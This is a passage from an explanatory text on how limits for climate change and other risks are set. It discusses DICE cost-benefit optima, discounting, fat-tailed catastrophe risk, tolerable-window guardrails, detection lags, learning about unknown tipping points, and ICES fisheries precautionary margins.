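The damage is a fraction of output that grows with the square of the warming. The cost of cutting emissions grows even faster with the share of emissions avoided. Nordhaus (2016), in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change in an Era of Minimal Climate Policies*, raised that share to the power 2.6. At the start of his calculation, ending all emissions at once would have taken 7.41 per cent of world output, but ending half of them only 1.2 per cent. The first cuts are therefore cheap and prevent the most harmful part of the warming. Each further cut costs more and prevents less harm, until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage it would do.

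To find that point, a computer compares possible paths of emission cuts and investment over several centuries and selects the one with the greatest total wellbeing. The "optimal" warming that economists quote from DICE is the warming on this path in 2100.

Adding up wellbeing over centuries requires a discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. In its simplest form:

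discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and *δ* lowers the weight of later generations only because they live later. Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5 per cent and *η* at 1.45, so growth of 2 per cent a year gives a discount rate of 4.4 per cent. At that rate, a million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts as about $13,500 today, compared with about $85,000 at a rate of 2.5 per cent.

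Nordhaus chose these values so that the model would reproduce the returns people earn on investments. The argument is that future people would be better off with a power station or a school that earns 4 per cent a year than with an emission cut that earns 2. Others, including Nicholas Stern in his 2006 review for the British government, choose the rate on ethical grounds. Market returns show how living people trade off their own consumption, not what they owe to people who are not yet born. With *δ* at 1.5 per cent, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts 77 per cent less than that of someone alive today.

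### From 3.5 °C to 2 °C in the same model

The 2016 version of DICE gave an optimum of 3.5 °C in 2100, and Nordhaus wrote that the 2 °C limit appeared infeasible. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes a version that gives 2.6 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus measure warming from 1765, which makes their temperatures slightly higher than they would be with the usual baseline.

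Several revisions contributed to the drop of almost a degree. Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the model of the carbon cycle, allowed for cuts in methane and other gases as well as industrial CO₂, and revised the discounting. They also raised the damage at 3 °C from about 2 per cent of output to 3.1 per cent. Of this, 1.6 points come from a survey of published damage estimates. Nearly half comes from two other sources, with 1 point from a single study of tipping points and half a point from a "judgmental adjustment" for everything the estimates leave out. The surveyed studies generally omit biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

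Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, had already shown how far such revisions can move the result. They kept the structure of Nordhaus's 2016 model and replaced its inputs one at a time. A newer climate module lowered the optimal warming from 3.5 °C to just below 3 °C. They then used a damage estimate from a statistical review that corrected for studies reusing each other's numbers. This raised the estimated loss at 3 °C from 2.1 to 6.7 per cent of output and lowered the optimum to 2.2 °C. Both changes were made with Nordhaus's own discounting.

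The other views on discounting come from a survey of 173 experts. The table shows three optima: one using Nordhaus's values, the median result from running the model once with each expert's values, and one using the median value of each parameter (a *δ* of 0.5 per cent and an *η* of 1).

| Version of the model | Nordhaus's discounting | Middle result of 173 runs | Middle values of *δ* and *η* |
|---|---|---|---|
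| Original DICE-2016 | 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.4 °C |
| With new climate module and damages | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Also with lower emissions of other gases | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Also with CO₂ removal from 2050 and a cap on the speed of cuts | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C |

In the final version, 76 per cent of the experts' discounting choices lead to an optimum below 2 °C, and 32 per cent to one below 1.5 °C. This refutes the idea that cost-benefit analysis as such conflicts with the Paris limits. It is weaker support for any particular number, because the middle two thirds of the experts' choices give optima from 1.2 to 2.2 °C, even with the same climate model and damages. The third row also assumes that emissions of methane and other gases will follow a path from a scenario with strict climate policy. The model contains no uncertainty, so actual warming under a policy with an optimum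 of 2.0 °C could easily exceed that level.

In *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020), Nicole Glanemann, Sven Willner and Anders Levermann gave DICE a different damage curve, derived from how national economies have grown in warmer and cooler years. The optimum was again close to the Paris limits, and it changed little when they varied the discounting. With damages that high, further emissions cuts are worth making until their cost rises too steeply, whatever weight one gives to the future.

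### Quadratic damage beyond the data

All these optima depend on the damage function, which analysts must extend to temperatures that no economy has experienced. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated theirs for warming of up to 4 °C and warn that it isn't well suited to greater warming. They also note that a quadratic curve ignores possible thresholds.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), examined how much this matters. He started from a quadratic function close to the one in older versions of DICE. If *T* is the warming in °C, the damage index is

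*d* = (*T* / 20.46)²

and the fraction of output lost is *d* / (1 + *d*), which can never exceed 100 per cent. He then added a second term:

*d* = (*T* / 20.46)² + (*T* / 6.081)<sup>6.754</sup>

The table compares the losses from both functions, with the DICE-2023 curve added for reference.

| Warming | Quadratic | With Weitzman's extra term | DICE-2023 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
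| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% | 12% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% | 50% |

At 2 °C, Weitzman's two functions differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than damage studies disagree with each other. At 3 °C they give losses of 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of world output, too close to distinguish reliably by surveying existing estimates. By 4 °C, at the edge of the evidence, they differ clearly. At 6 °C, one gives a permanent loss of output comparable to a bad recession, while the other gives a loss of half the world's output.

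Weitzman derived the exponent of 6.754 from two assumptions, not from measurements. He assumed that warming of 6 °C would destroy half of output and that 12 °C would destroy 99 per cent. The index *d* must then be 1 at 6 °C and 99 at 12 °C. Subtracting the quadratic part leaves 0.914 and 98.66, so the extra term has to grow 108-fold when the temperature doubles. This gives an exponent of 6.754, because 2 to the power 6.754 is 108. Assuming that 6 °C would destroy a quarter of output would have given a different exponent and fitted the data at 2 °C equally well.

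The quadratic is equally a guess at these temperatures, and a less plausible one. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be about seven times richer in a century. A loss of 26 per cent at 12 °C of warming would still leave them more than five times richer than today. But the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that, with 11 or 12 °C of warming, heat and humidity could kill a healthy person at rest in most of the places where people now live.

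Few people expect warming of 12 °C, but whether such warming matters for a limit depends on both its probability and the damage it would do. Weitzman's numerical examples combine steep damages with a higher probability of extreme warming than is usually assumed. They suggest that the usual assumptions considerably understate the losses from uncertainty, and that the main reason to keep greenhouse gases down is to insure against catastrophe.

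### The dismal theorem

Weitzman had made a more radical argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that under certain assumptions the expected loss from an uncertain future has no upper bound, and he called this the dismal theorem. It needs three assumptions:

- People do not know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and have to estimate this from a limited number of observations.
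- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- There is no floor below which consumption cannot fall.

The first assumption produces a fat tail. If people knew the spread, they could use a bell curve, on which the probability of extreme outcomes falls very quickly. With few observations, the true spread may be much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the center, for example as 1/*x*⁴. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

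Weitzman then asked how much people should give up today to guarantee themselves one more unit of consumption in the future. Suppose a catastrophe of size *x* reduces consumption to *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> of its present level, and *η* is 2. An extra unit is then worth *e*<sup>2*x*</sup> times as much as it is today. The expected value is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the probability of its *x*. The table shows these products for four sizes of catastrophe, with relative weights of *e*<sup>−*x*²/2</sup> for a thin tail and 1/*x*⁴ for a fat one.

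| Size *x* | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × thin-tail weight | Value × fat-tail weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.08 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 485 million | almost 0 | 48,500 |

The worst catastrophes add almost nothing to the sum with the thin tail, because they are so improbable. With the fat tail, the contribution falls at first as severity increases but then grows without limit, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite. This happens for every positive *η* and every power in the tail, although the growth starts at more severe catastrophes when the tail is thinner.

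Setting a floor on consumption makes the sum finite again. In the table, a floor at 0.7 per cent of present consumption would exclude the last row and everything beyond it. Weitzman included such a floor, which he linked to the value people place on survival, and showed that the expected loss grows without bound as the floor falls. The answer therefore depends mostly on where the analyst sets the floor, and nobody has data for choosing that level.

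The theorem gives a reason to distrust an optimum from a model that leaves out the tail, but it doesn't provide a number to use instead. As long as some chance of extreme warming remains, even a strict policy has an unbounded expected loss, so a 1.5 °C limit and a 3 °C limit both come out as infinitely bad and the theorem can't rank them. Nor does it imply that people should stop all emissions immediately or at any price. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids or engineered pandemics if their tails were fat, and a society can't spend everything it has on each of them.

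Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but considered the theorem's conditions too special to apply widely. If consumption became infinitely valuable near zero, people would sacrifice almost everything to remove even the tiniest chance of extinction, and they evidently don't. He also objected that the theorem does not account for learning. If warming were heading for catastrophe, people would notice and could cut emissions faster. In his experiments with DICE, a collapse required an extremely sensitive climate, very steep damages and a failure of policy, all at once.

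Weitzman answered in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). He took the infinity as a warning that results can depend heavily on how a modeller treats the worst cases, not as a literal value. He thought anyone presenting a precise optimum should have to show that it holds under other treatments of those cases. He also doubted that people could correct course later, because CO₂ stays in the air for centuries and the oceans warm slowly. By the time people detect an extreme outcome, much of the harm may already be unavoidable.

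Nordhaus is right that a floor or a thinner tail makes the loss finite, but the loss could still be large, and his later work on uncertainty doesn't show how large. In the 2016 study, he divided the range of each of five uncertain quantities into fifths, used the average of each fifth, and ran all 3,125 combinations. Uncertainty raised the estimated harm from a tonne of CO₂ by only about 15 per cent. But averaging the worst fifth mixes the one-in-a-thousand case with many less extreme ones, and he kept the damages quadratic, so the calculation excluded most of what worried Weitzman.

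The same study tested the argument about learning and found that having to wait until 2050 to learn which combination was true raised the best carbon price in 2015 by just 6 per cent, from $34 to $36 a tonne. Nordhaus added that this result would need another look if the model contained sharp discontinuities. For harm that is steep and shows up late, the disagreement is therefore about whether people can find out in time. Models that include risk more fully tend to favour early caution. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023) treated emission cuts somewhat like a financial investment under uncertainty and found support for the Paris limits across a variety of assumptions. In its model, the risk of high damages in the distant future leads to strict cuts in the near term.

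### The tolerable windows method

If nobody can say how much a catastrophe would cost, it may be easier to agree to avoid it. The German council took this approach, and Gerhard Petschel-Held and colleagues worked out its mathematics in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999). Analysts who use the method go through three steps:

1. They fix the impacts that people would find intolerable. Besides warming of more than 2 °C, the German council ruled out warming faster than 0.2 °C per decade.
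2. They fix the intolerable costs of avoiding those impacts, for example as a maximum loss of income or a maximum speed of emission cuts.
3. They use a climate model to calculate every emission path that respects all of these guardrails.

This leaves a set of permitted paths, and politicians can choose among them for other reasons, such as fairness between countries. Analysts often draw the set as a corridor between the highest and lowest emissions that any permitted path reaches in each year, but not every path inside the corridor is permitted. A country that stayed at the upper edge for thirty years would have emitted so much that it would then have to cut faster than the guardrail on costs allows.

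A simplified version needs only the remaining carbon budgets for an even chance of keeping to each limit, 1,055 billion tonnes of CO₂ for 2 °C and 170 billion for 1.5 °C. Suppose people find it intolerable to cut emissions by more than 5 per cent a year. If they emit 42 billion tonnes in the first year, as they do now, and 5 per cent less in each following year, their emissions would total 42 / 0.05 = 840 billion tonnes over all time. That is 215 billion tonnes below the 2 °C budget. They could use the difference to hold emissions steady for about five years before cutting, or start at once and cut by only 4 per cent a year, which adds up to 1,050 billion tonnes.

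For 1.5 °C, emissions would total nearly five times the budget even with the fastest tolerable cuts, so no path stays within all the guardrails. People could relax a guardrail by accepting either more warming, about 1.9 °C if one interpolates between the two budgets, or cuts of about 25 per cent a year. Or they could plan to remove CO₂ from the air later, which allows an overshoot of the limit for some decades and adds the risk that the removal never happens. The method identifies which commitments conflict but not which to drop, because it treats both kinds of outcome as intolerable and has no way to compare them.

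The same conflict arises when modellers impose a temperature limit on DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus call a 1.5 °C limit infeasible because they found that it would require emissions to fall almost to zero within five years, through either a collapse of about 75 per cent in output or an implausibly fast switch to clean energy.

A finding that the window is empty depends on the model as well as on the world, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a precise optimum. The 2016 version ruled out limiting warming to 2 °C, while the 2023 version reaches that target with a carbon price of $200 a tonne in 2050. The difference comes from changes to the model. According to Hänsel and colleagues, the older carbon cycle exaggerated the effect of emissions on CO₂ concentrations in low-emission scenarios, and the older model allowed cuts only to industrial CO₂.

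### Knowledge and value judgements

A cost-benefit analyst needs to know the damage at every level of warming, the cost of every level of emission cuts, and the probability of each outcome. The analysis also requires value judgements. The choice of *δ* determines how much future people count. DICE treats humanity as one average person, so a dollar of damage counts the same whether a subsistence farmer or a millionaire loses it. The analyst must put a price on a species or a human life to include it, and leaving it out amounts to a price of zero. Even choosing the exponent of the damage function is a value judgement, because it determines how much weight a catastrophe gets.

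The tolerable windows method requires less knowledge. Analysts need to know where intolerable harm begins and how emissions lead to it, but not what the harm is worth. That helps when the damage is hard to price, but the resulting limit depends heavily on the critical level, which is usually the least certain part. The main value judgement is visible because people must say what they find intolerable. A less obvious judgement is that everything inside the guardrails is equally acceptable. If both are inside, warming of 1.9 °C counts as no worse than warming of 1.2 °C, even if avoiding the extra warming would be cheap and would save most of the world's coral. Analysts must also decide how likely a path must be to stay inside the guardrails, and the smaller the risk they accept, the narrower the window becomes.

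When harm rises in one large step at a known level, both methods set the limit just below that level, unless stopping there costs more than the harm. Barrage and Nordhaus observe that a strict temperature limit is equivalent to a damage function with a sharp kink at that temperature. Existing damage studies show no such kink at 2 °C. Anyone who defends 2 °C as a strict limit therefore has to argue that the studies miss something, or that the limit is worth its cost as insurance.

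In the DICE-2023 model, the optimal path, which reaches 2.6 °C, adds $119.7 trillion to the present value of all future consumption compared with current policies. The path that stays within 2 °C adds $107.3 trillion. The stricter limit therefore costs $12.4 trillion, or about 0.2 per cent of that present value. The real cost would be higher, because the model assumes that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price. But the estimate leaves out the benefit of a lower chance of catastrophe. If people discount at 2 per cent a year, or if damage at 3 °C is 9 per cent of output instead of 3.1, the 2 °C limit passes the cost-benefit test even without counting its value as insurance.

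## How delay lowers the level at which activity must stop

People can choose a limit by either method and still fail to stop there, because activity usually keeps growing during the physical, detection and response lags. The longer these lags are in total, the further below the critical level people have to begin stopping.

The size of the effect follows from elementary arithmetic. The formula and figures here are illustrations and do not come from a published study. Suppose an activity doubles every *d* months and passes its critical level *C* today. If the three lags add up to *L* months and people act only when they see harm, the activity ends at

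final level = *C* × 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

To end at *C* instead, people must set the trigger lower by the same factor, at *C* × 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup>. If activity grows by a fixed amount *r* each month, they only have to subtract the growth during the lag, which puts the trigger at *C* − *rL*. The table compares a doubling every four months with steady growth of 2 units a month, using a critical level of 100.

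| Total lag | Doubling: final level if people wait for harm | Doubling: level at which stopping must begin | Steady growth: final level if people wait for harm | Steady growth: level at which stopping must begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 119 | 84 | 102 | 98 |
| 4 months | 200 | 50 | 108 | 92 |
| 12 months | 800 | 12.5 | 124 | 76 |
| 24 months | 6,400 | 1.6 | 148 | 52 |

If activity doubles every four months, it must stop at half the critical level when the lag is four months, and at an eighth when the lag is a year. Cutting four months from any of the lags doubles the level at which activity can stop. If activity instead grows by a constant amount each month, the same cut raises that level by only 8 units.

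Which lags count depends on what people can measure. Suppose the year consists of six months before harm appears, two before anyone discovers it and four before action takes effect. People who rely on harm as their signal would need some milder harm of the same kind that begins at an eighth of the critical level, and there may not be one. People who can measure the activity itself face only the last four months, so they can begin acting at half the critical level. This is a strong practical reason to set limits on a proxy that people can read immediately.

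The calculation assumes that growth stays constant, that everyone knows the critical level and the lags, and that activity stops completely once the response takes effect. Alarm might slow growth earlier, which would make the result too pessimistic, but uncertainty about the lag or the growth rate makes it too optimistic. If the lag is equally likely to be four or twelve months, planning for the average of eight means stopping at 25. If the lag is then twelve months, activity still reaches 200, twice the critical level. Activity also reaches 200 if people plan for the twelve-month lag and stop at 12.5, expecting activity to double every four months, but it doubles every three.

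### Late confirmation of 1.5 °C

Climate change is close to the linear case, because steady emissions warm the planet by about the same amount each year. The physical lag between emissions and surface warming is fairly short, but the detection lag is surprisingly long given that thousands of thermometers measure temperature every day.

Scientists usually judge warming by a 20-year average, because natural variations such as El Niño can push a single year's temperature up or down by a tenth of a degree or more. One year above 1.5 °C therefore does not count as passing the 1.5 °C limit. The IPCC dates a crossing to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the level, so no one can calculate the date until the second half of the period has passed. Richard Betts and colleagues pointed out in *Nature* in 2023 that this would delay formal recognition of 1.5 °C by about ten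 years.

Human-caused warming was about 1.39 °C at the end of 2025. At the recent rate of 0.27 °C per decade, it would reach 1.5 °C around 2030, but we could not confirm this from the 20-year average until around 2040, when warming would already be about 1.77 °C. If emissions stayed at their present level, people would emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between those dates.

Cutting emissions also takes time. If governments began only in 2040 and cut emissions evenly to zero over 25 years, yearly warming would shrink roughly in proportion, adding about 0.34 °C and bringing the total to about 2.1 °C. To stop at 1.5 °C with the same two delays, governments would have had to respond to confirmation that warming had passed about 0.9 °C.

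This calculation shows the effect of waiting for formal confirmation that warming has passed the limit. It is not a forecast, because governments haven't made emission cuts conditional on that confirmation. The delay matters most where a legal duty or a political argument depends on whether warming has passed the limit, because for a decade after it has, one side could correctly say that this hasn't been confirmed.

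Betts and colleagues proposed to shorten the wait by combining the last ten years of observations with model projections or forecasts for the next ten, which gives a 20-year average centred on the present. Because half of that period is modelled, people who distrust the forecasts can dispute whether the world has crossed the threshold. In their yearly indicators, Piers Forster and his colleagues instead estimate the human contribution statistically and remove natural variation, which gives a figure for the current year.

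2024 was the first calendar year with average warming above 1.5 °C. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025 that the first such year most probably falls within the 20-year period whose average warming will be 1.5 °C. This gives an early warning but not a precise date, because the midpoint of that period could be up to ten years before or after 2024.

### If disaster follows at once, past levels are safe

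With earlier confirmation, people would know sooner that they had passed the limit, but they still would not know whether they had passed a critical level. Economists have studied how a planner should act when a critical level exists and nobody knows where it is. The best course depends on what the planner can learn from having reached a level without harm.

In the simplest models, disaster strikes as soon as activity passes the critical level. Every level that people have already reached without a disaster must then be safe. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel worked out the consequences in the 1990s for problems such as salt water entering overused groundwater and, later, global warming. Going beyond the highest level so far brings some extra benefit and some chance of disaster. The planner should continue until

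benefit of one more unit = chance that this unit triggers the disaster × damage from the disaster

Suppose this balance falls at level 40, and that people would choose level 70 if no disaster were possible. A society that starts at 20 should go up to 40 and stop. A society that starts at 80 should come down to 70, because ordinary costs outweigh the benefits above 70. But a society that starts at 55 should stay there. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going lower would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because 55 has already proved safe. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove this result again under weaker assumptions and call the constant path, like the one at 55, its striking part.

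Two societies with the same values and scientific knowledge can therefore end up with different limits, 40 and 55, only because one was less careful in the past. In the model, each society starts from the level it inherited and has no reason to reduce it.

Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, put this kind of learning into a version of the DICE model. Their earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), sets out the details. The planner believes that the critical temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27 °C. The chance of crossing it in the next step is

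(new temperature − highest so far) / (4.27 − highest so far)

A rise from 1.0 to 1.1 °C carries a risk of about 3 per cent. If nothing has happened by 3.0 °C, a rise to 3.1 °C carries a risk of about 8 per cent. The risk grows because each harmless step shows that the temperatures already passed were safe, which concentrates the remaining probability on those ahead. In this model, a long record of safety means there is no need to retreat, but it also calls for more care with the next step.

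Lemoine and Traeger considered two kinds of tipping point. One makes the climate more sensitive, so that doubling carbon dioxide causes 4, 5 or 6 °C of warming instead of 3 °C. The other slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Without either, the best policy lets warming peak at 3.3 °C in 2187. The possibility of the strongest change in sensitivity lowers the peak to 2.8 °C, and that of the strongest change in carbon removal lowers it to 3.0 °C. These possibilities raise the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 a tonne to $13.50 and $14 respectively. All these results assume that the planner happens never to cross a tipping point.

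The working paper also examines the delay between emissions and warming. If temperature responded to carbon dioxide immediately, the best policy would hold carbon dioxide constant for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. Emitting one more tonne would risk warming beyond the range known to be safe, while emitting one tonne less would not reduce that risk. With realistic delays, this year's emissions have little effect on next year's temperature, so policy cannot hold temperature exactly at the limit. Temperature peaks only when carbon dioxide is already falling. Lemoine and Traeger note that, because of the delay, the planet can also cross a critical level after carbon dioxide concentrations have stopped rising.

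More recent work still assumes that disaster follows at once. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, added random fluctuations to a model in which people extract a resource until it tips at some unknown low level of reserves. As long as reserves stay above their previous minimum, people run no immediate risk and learn nothing new. In some versions, no policy achieves the best possible result, and people come closest to it by extracting extremely fast to find the tipping point. That strategy makes sense only if people find out immediately that the system has tipped.

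### Stress that builds up at a constant level

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner knows that the present temperature is safe because any damage would already have appeared. This assumption is doubtful for ice sheets and coral reefs. Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, model a delay between the physical variable that people control and the risk of catastrophe. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) describes their climate example, in which warming causes environmental stress to build up and may trigger a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised.

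The time spent at a given temperature therefore matters. If stress continues to build up at 1.5 °C, ten years without harm at that temperature are weak evidence that the next fifty will be safe. A limit on temperature alone doesn't account for duration, even though a brief overshoot might do less damage than a long stay just below the limit.

One of the two usual approaches treats a catastrophe as inevitable, so people can influence only when it happens. The other assumes that risk responds immediately to what people do and disappears as soon as they stop exploring higher levels of stress. With inertia risk, the probability of a catastrophe ever occurring can be anything from 0 to 1, and the best policy can depend on the path that led to the present. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Crépin works, argues that managers who take the delay into account may gain time to react and even avert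 the catastrophe. This is possible only if stress is still below the level at which the system tips.

### When the critical level may already be behind us

Liski and Salanié go further and assume that nobody can observe when the system tips. Their planner controls a stock, such as the total carbon dioxide emitted or the number of people infected with a virus. If the stock ever exceeds an unknown critical level, it triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. Until the catastrophe arrives, everything looks the same as if the stock had never exceeded that level. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater who has caused the first crack in the ice but has not yet fallen through.

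They define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past activity has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred so far. A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose people raise the stock once, and there is a probability *p* that this step crosses the critical level. If the average delay is *m* years and no catastrophe has occurred after *t* years, then

legacy = *p* × *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>)

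The table starts with an even chance that the step crossed the critical level.

| Years without a catastrophe | Legacy if the average delay is 20 years | Legacy if the average delay is 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 50% |
| 20 | 27% | 49% |
| 40 | 12% | 49% |
| 60 | 5% | 49% |

Without a delay, the legacy would drop to zero immediately. With an average delay of 20 years, people need about 60 years without visible harm to become 95 per cent confident that the step was safe. With a delay of 1,000 years, which is short for an ice sheet, they learn almost nothing in a lifetime.

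Waiting for this kind of reassurance is even less practical when an activity is growing fast. If the average delay is only twelve months, the legacy takes about 35 months to fall from 50 to 5 per cent. An activity that doubles every four months would grow more than 400-fold in that time, and each new level would start its own period of doubt. The speed of growth therefore matters as well as the level reached, because a rapid recent increase leaves a greater legacy than a slow one to the same level.

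The formula relies on Liski and Salanié's simplifying assumption that a catastrophe, once triggered, is equally likely to arrive in any year, including the first. Many real systems need time to change, so early years without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence that none has been triggered than the table suggests.

### When delay argues for less caution

A planner who may already have triggered a catastrophe has two reasons for restraint. Going further might trigger a new catastrophe, and it might worsen one already on its way. Liski and Salanié define a benchmark level for each. *Q*<sub>E</sub> is the level at which the planner would stop exploring if certain that nothing had been triggered yet. *Q*<sub>D</sub> is the level to aim for if a catastrophe were certain to come. The best policy depends on which of the two is lower.

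If *Q*<sub>E</sub> is lower, people can do relatively little to soften the catastrophe by holding back. The best policy then raises the stock steadily and stops at a level where

benefit of one more unit = *w* × [(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *D* + *π* × *D*′]

Here *π* is the legacy, *λ* is the risk that one more unit triggers a catastrophe if none is pending, *D* is the damage from a catastrophe, and *D*′ is the extra damage from having one more unit when the catastrophe arrives. The factor *w* discounts the damage because it comes later. It equals 1 / (1 + *ρm*), where *ρ* is the discount rate and *m* is the average delay. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, *w* is 0.56 for a delay of 20 years and 0.11 for a delay of 200 years.

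Delay therefore reduces caution in two ways. First, the planner discounts a distant catastrophe, so it counts for less today. Second, the planner becomes more fatalistic as the legacy rises, giving more weight to *D*′, which is small in this case, and less to the risk of triggering something new. If the catastrophe is probably coming anyway, the planner prefers to enjoy the benefits before it arrives.

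Liski and Salanié illustrate this with a pandemic in which too many infections may cause the health system to collapse. In one simulation, a planner who gives great weight to economic output starts with 32 infections, in the model's units. The planner would stop at 50 if certain that no collapse was pending, but would aim for 110 if certain that one was. A high enough legacy makes the best carbon budget unlimited, so people are certain to trigger the catastrophe if they have not already.

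If *Q*<sub>D</sub> is lower, the conclusion reverses and a higher legacy leads to a stricter response, because cutting back now would greatly reduce the damage. In another simulation, the planner starts with 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming, relaxes the restrictions and lets infections return to 230. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level of infections. In the corresponding carbon example, people remove carbon dioxide from the air for some years, emit until the total is back where it started, and then stop emitting for good.

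The length of the delay can decide whether a planner should hold back or carry on. In Liski and Salanié's simple carbon model, the planner compares the benefit of emitting a tonne with the discounted extra damage that tonne would do when the catastrophe arrives. Suppose the benefit is $100 and the extra damage is $300. With an average delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 4 per cent, the damage counts as $167 today, so the planner should hold back. With an average delay of 200 years, the same physical damage counts as $33, so the planner should carry on. Much of the case for less caution therefore depends on the discount rate, which is ethically disputed.

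People who want the same things can also disagree about what to do because they hold different beliefs about the past. Liski and Salanié suggest this as one explanation for why Sweden had milder Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. His argument fits the model's fatalistic planner, but Liski and Salanié made this interpretation after the event and did not test it against other explanations.

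When it is uncertain whether a tipping point has passed, the best policy can also alternate between strong and weak periods as the perceived danger changes. Tankov and De Angelis (2025) found this in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, which combines an uncertain carbon budget with noisy detection of the tipping point. They assume that people are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point and fear the damage afterwards, so the result partly reflects that reluctance.

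The fatalistic argument has a serious gap when applied to climate change, because the climate has many systems with different critical levels. Liski and Salanié's model contains only one catastrophe, which people cannot cancel once they have triggered it, and the planner's choices end when it arrives. In the real climate, warm-water reefs may already be past their critical level, but the best estimates for the Amazon and the main Atlantic current are far higher. Even if it is too late for the reefs, people still have good reason to avoid losing the other systems.

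## Safety margins and early warning signals

People need a safety margin for a system that has not yet tipped, because they may be wrong about where the critical level is and how close the system already is to it. Fisheries scientists, Earth system scientists and toxicologists all leave such a margin, but they calculate it in very different ways.

### The fisheries formula

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how much fish to catch in the north-east Atlantic, and it derives its margin from a stated probability. With fish, the danger lies below the critical level, so the limit is a minimum. If too few mature fish remain in the sea, they produce too few young to replace the fish that die. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) defines *B*<sub>lim</sub> as the stock size below which there is a high risk of this happening. Despite its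 name, *B*<sub>lim</sub> is an estimate of a critical level. The limit is a larger number, *B*<sub>pa</sub>, where "pa" stands for "precautionary approach":

*B*<sub>pa</sub> = *B*<sub>lim</sub> × *e*<sup>1.645*σ*</sup>

Here *σ* measures the error in the estimate of the current stock, meaning the total weight of mature fish. Scientists can't count the fish, so they estimate this weight from catches and surveys. The error is proportional to the stock and measured in natural logarithms, so with a *σ* of 0.2, about two thirds of estimates fall between 18 per cent below the true weight and 22 per cent above it.

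The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which has 5 per cent of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations below the centre. If the logarithm of the true stock follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate, the chance that the true stock is below *B*<sub>lim</sub> is exactly 5 per cent when

(ln estimate − ln *B*<sub>lim</sub>) / *σ* = 1.645

Solving this for the estimate gives the formula for *B*<sub>pa</sub>. Magnusson, who documented software for the calculation, explains that comparing the stock with *B*<sub>pa</sub> shows whether we are at least 95 per cent sure that it is above *B*<sub>lim</sub>.

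The table shows this calculation for a *B*<sub>lim</sub> of 100,000 tonnes. The last column shows the risk if managers use a standard 40 per cent margin whatever the error.

| *σ* | *B*<sub>pa</sub> | Chance that the true stock is below *B*<sub>lim</sub> when the estimate is 140,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 118,000 tonnes | less than 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 139,000 tonnes | 5% |
| 0.4 | 193,000 tonnes | 20% |
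| 0.6 | 268,000 tonnes | 29% |

ICES scientists commonly set *B*<sub>pa</sub> at 1.4 times *B*<sub>lim</sub>, which is right for a *σ* of 0.2. If the true *σ* is twice as large, the risk is four times what they intended.

For a maximum, such as the weight on a bridge, people divide by the same factor instead of multiplying. An engineer who thinks a bridge will fail at 40 tonnes would post a limit of 29 tonnes if *σ* is 0.2 and 21 tonnes if *σ* is 0.4. The 15-tonne limit in the earlier example corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.6.

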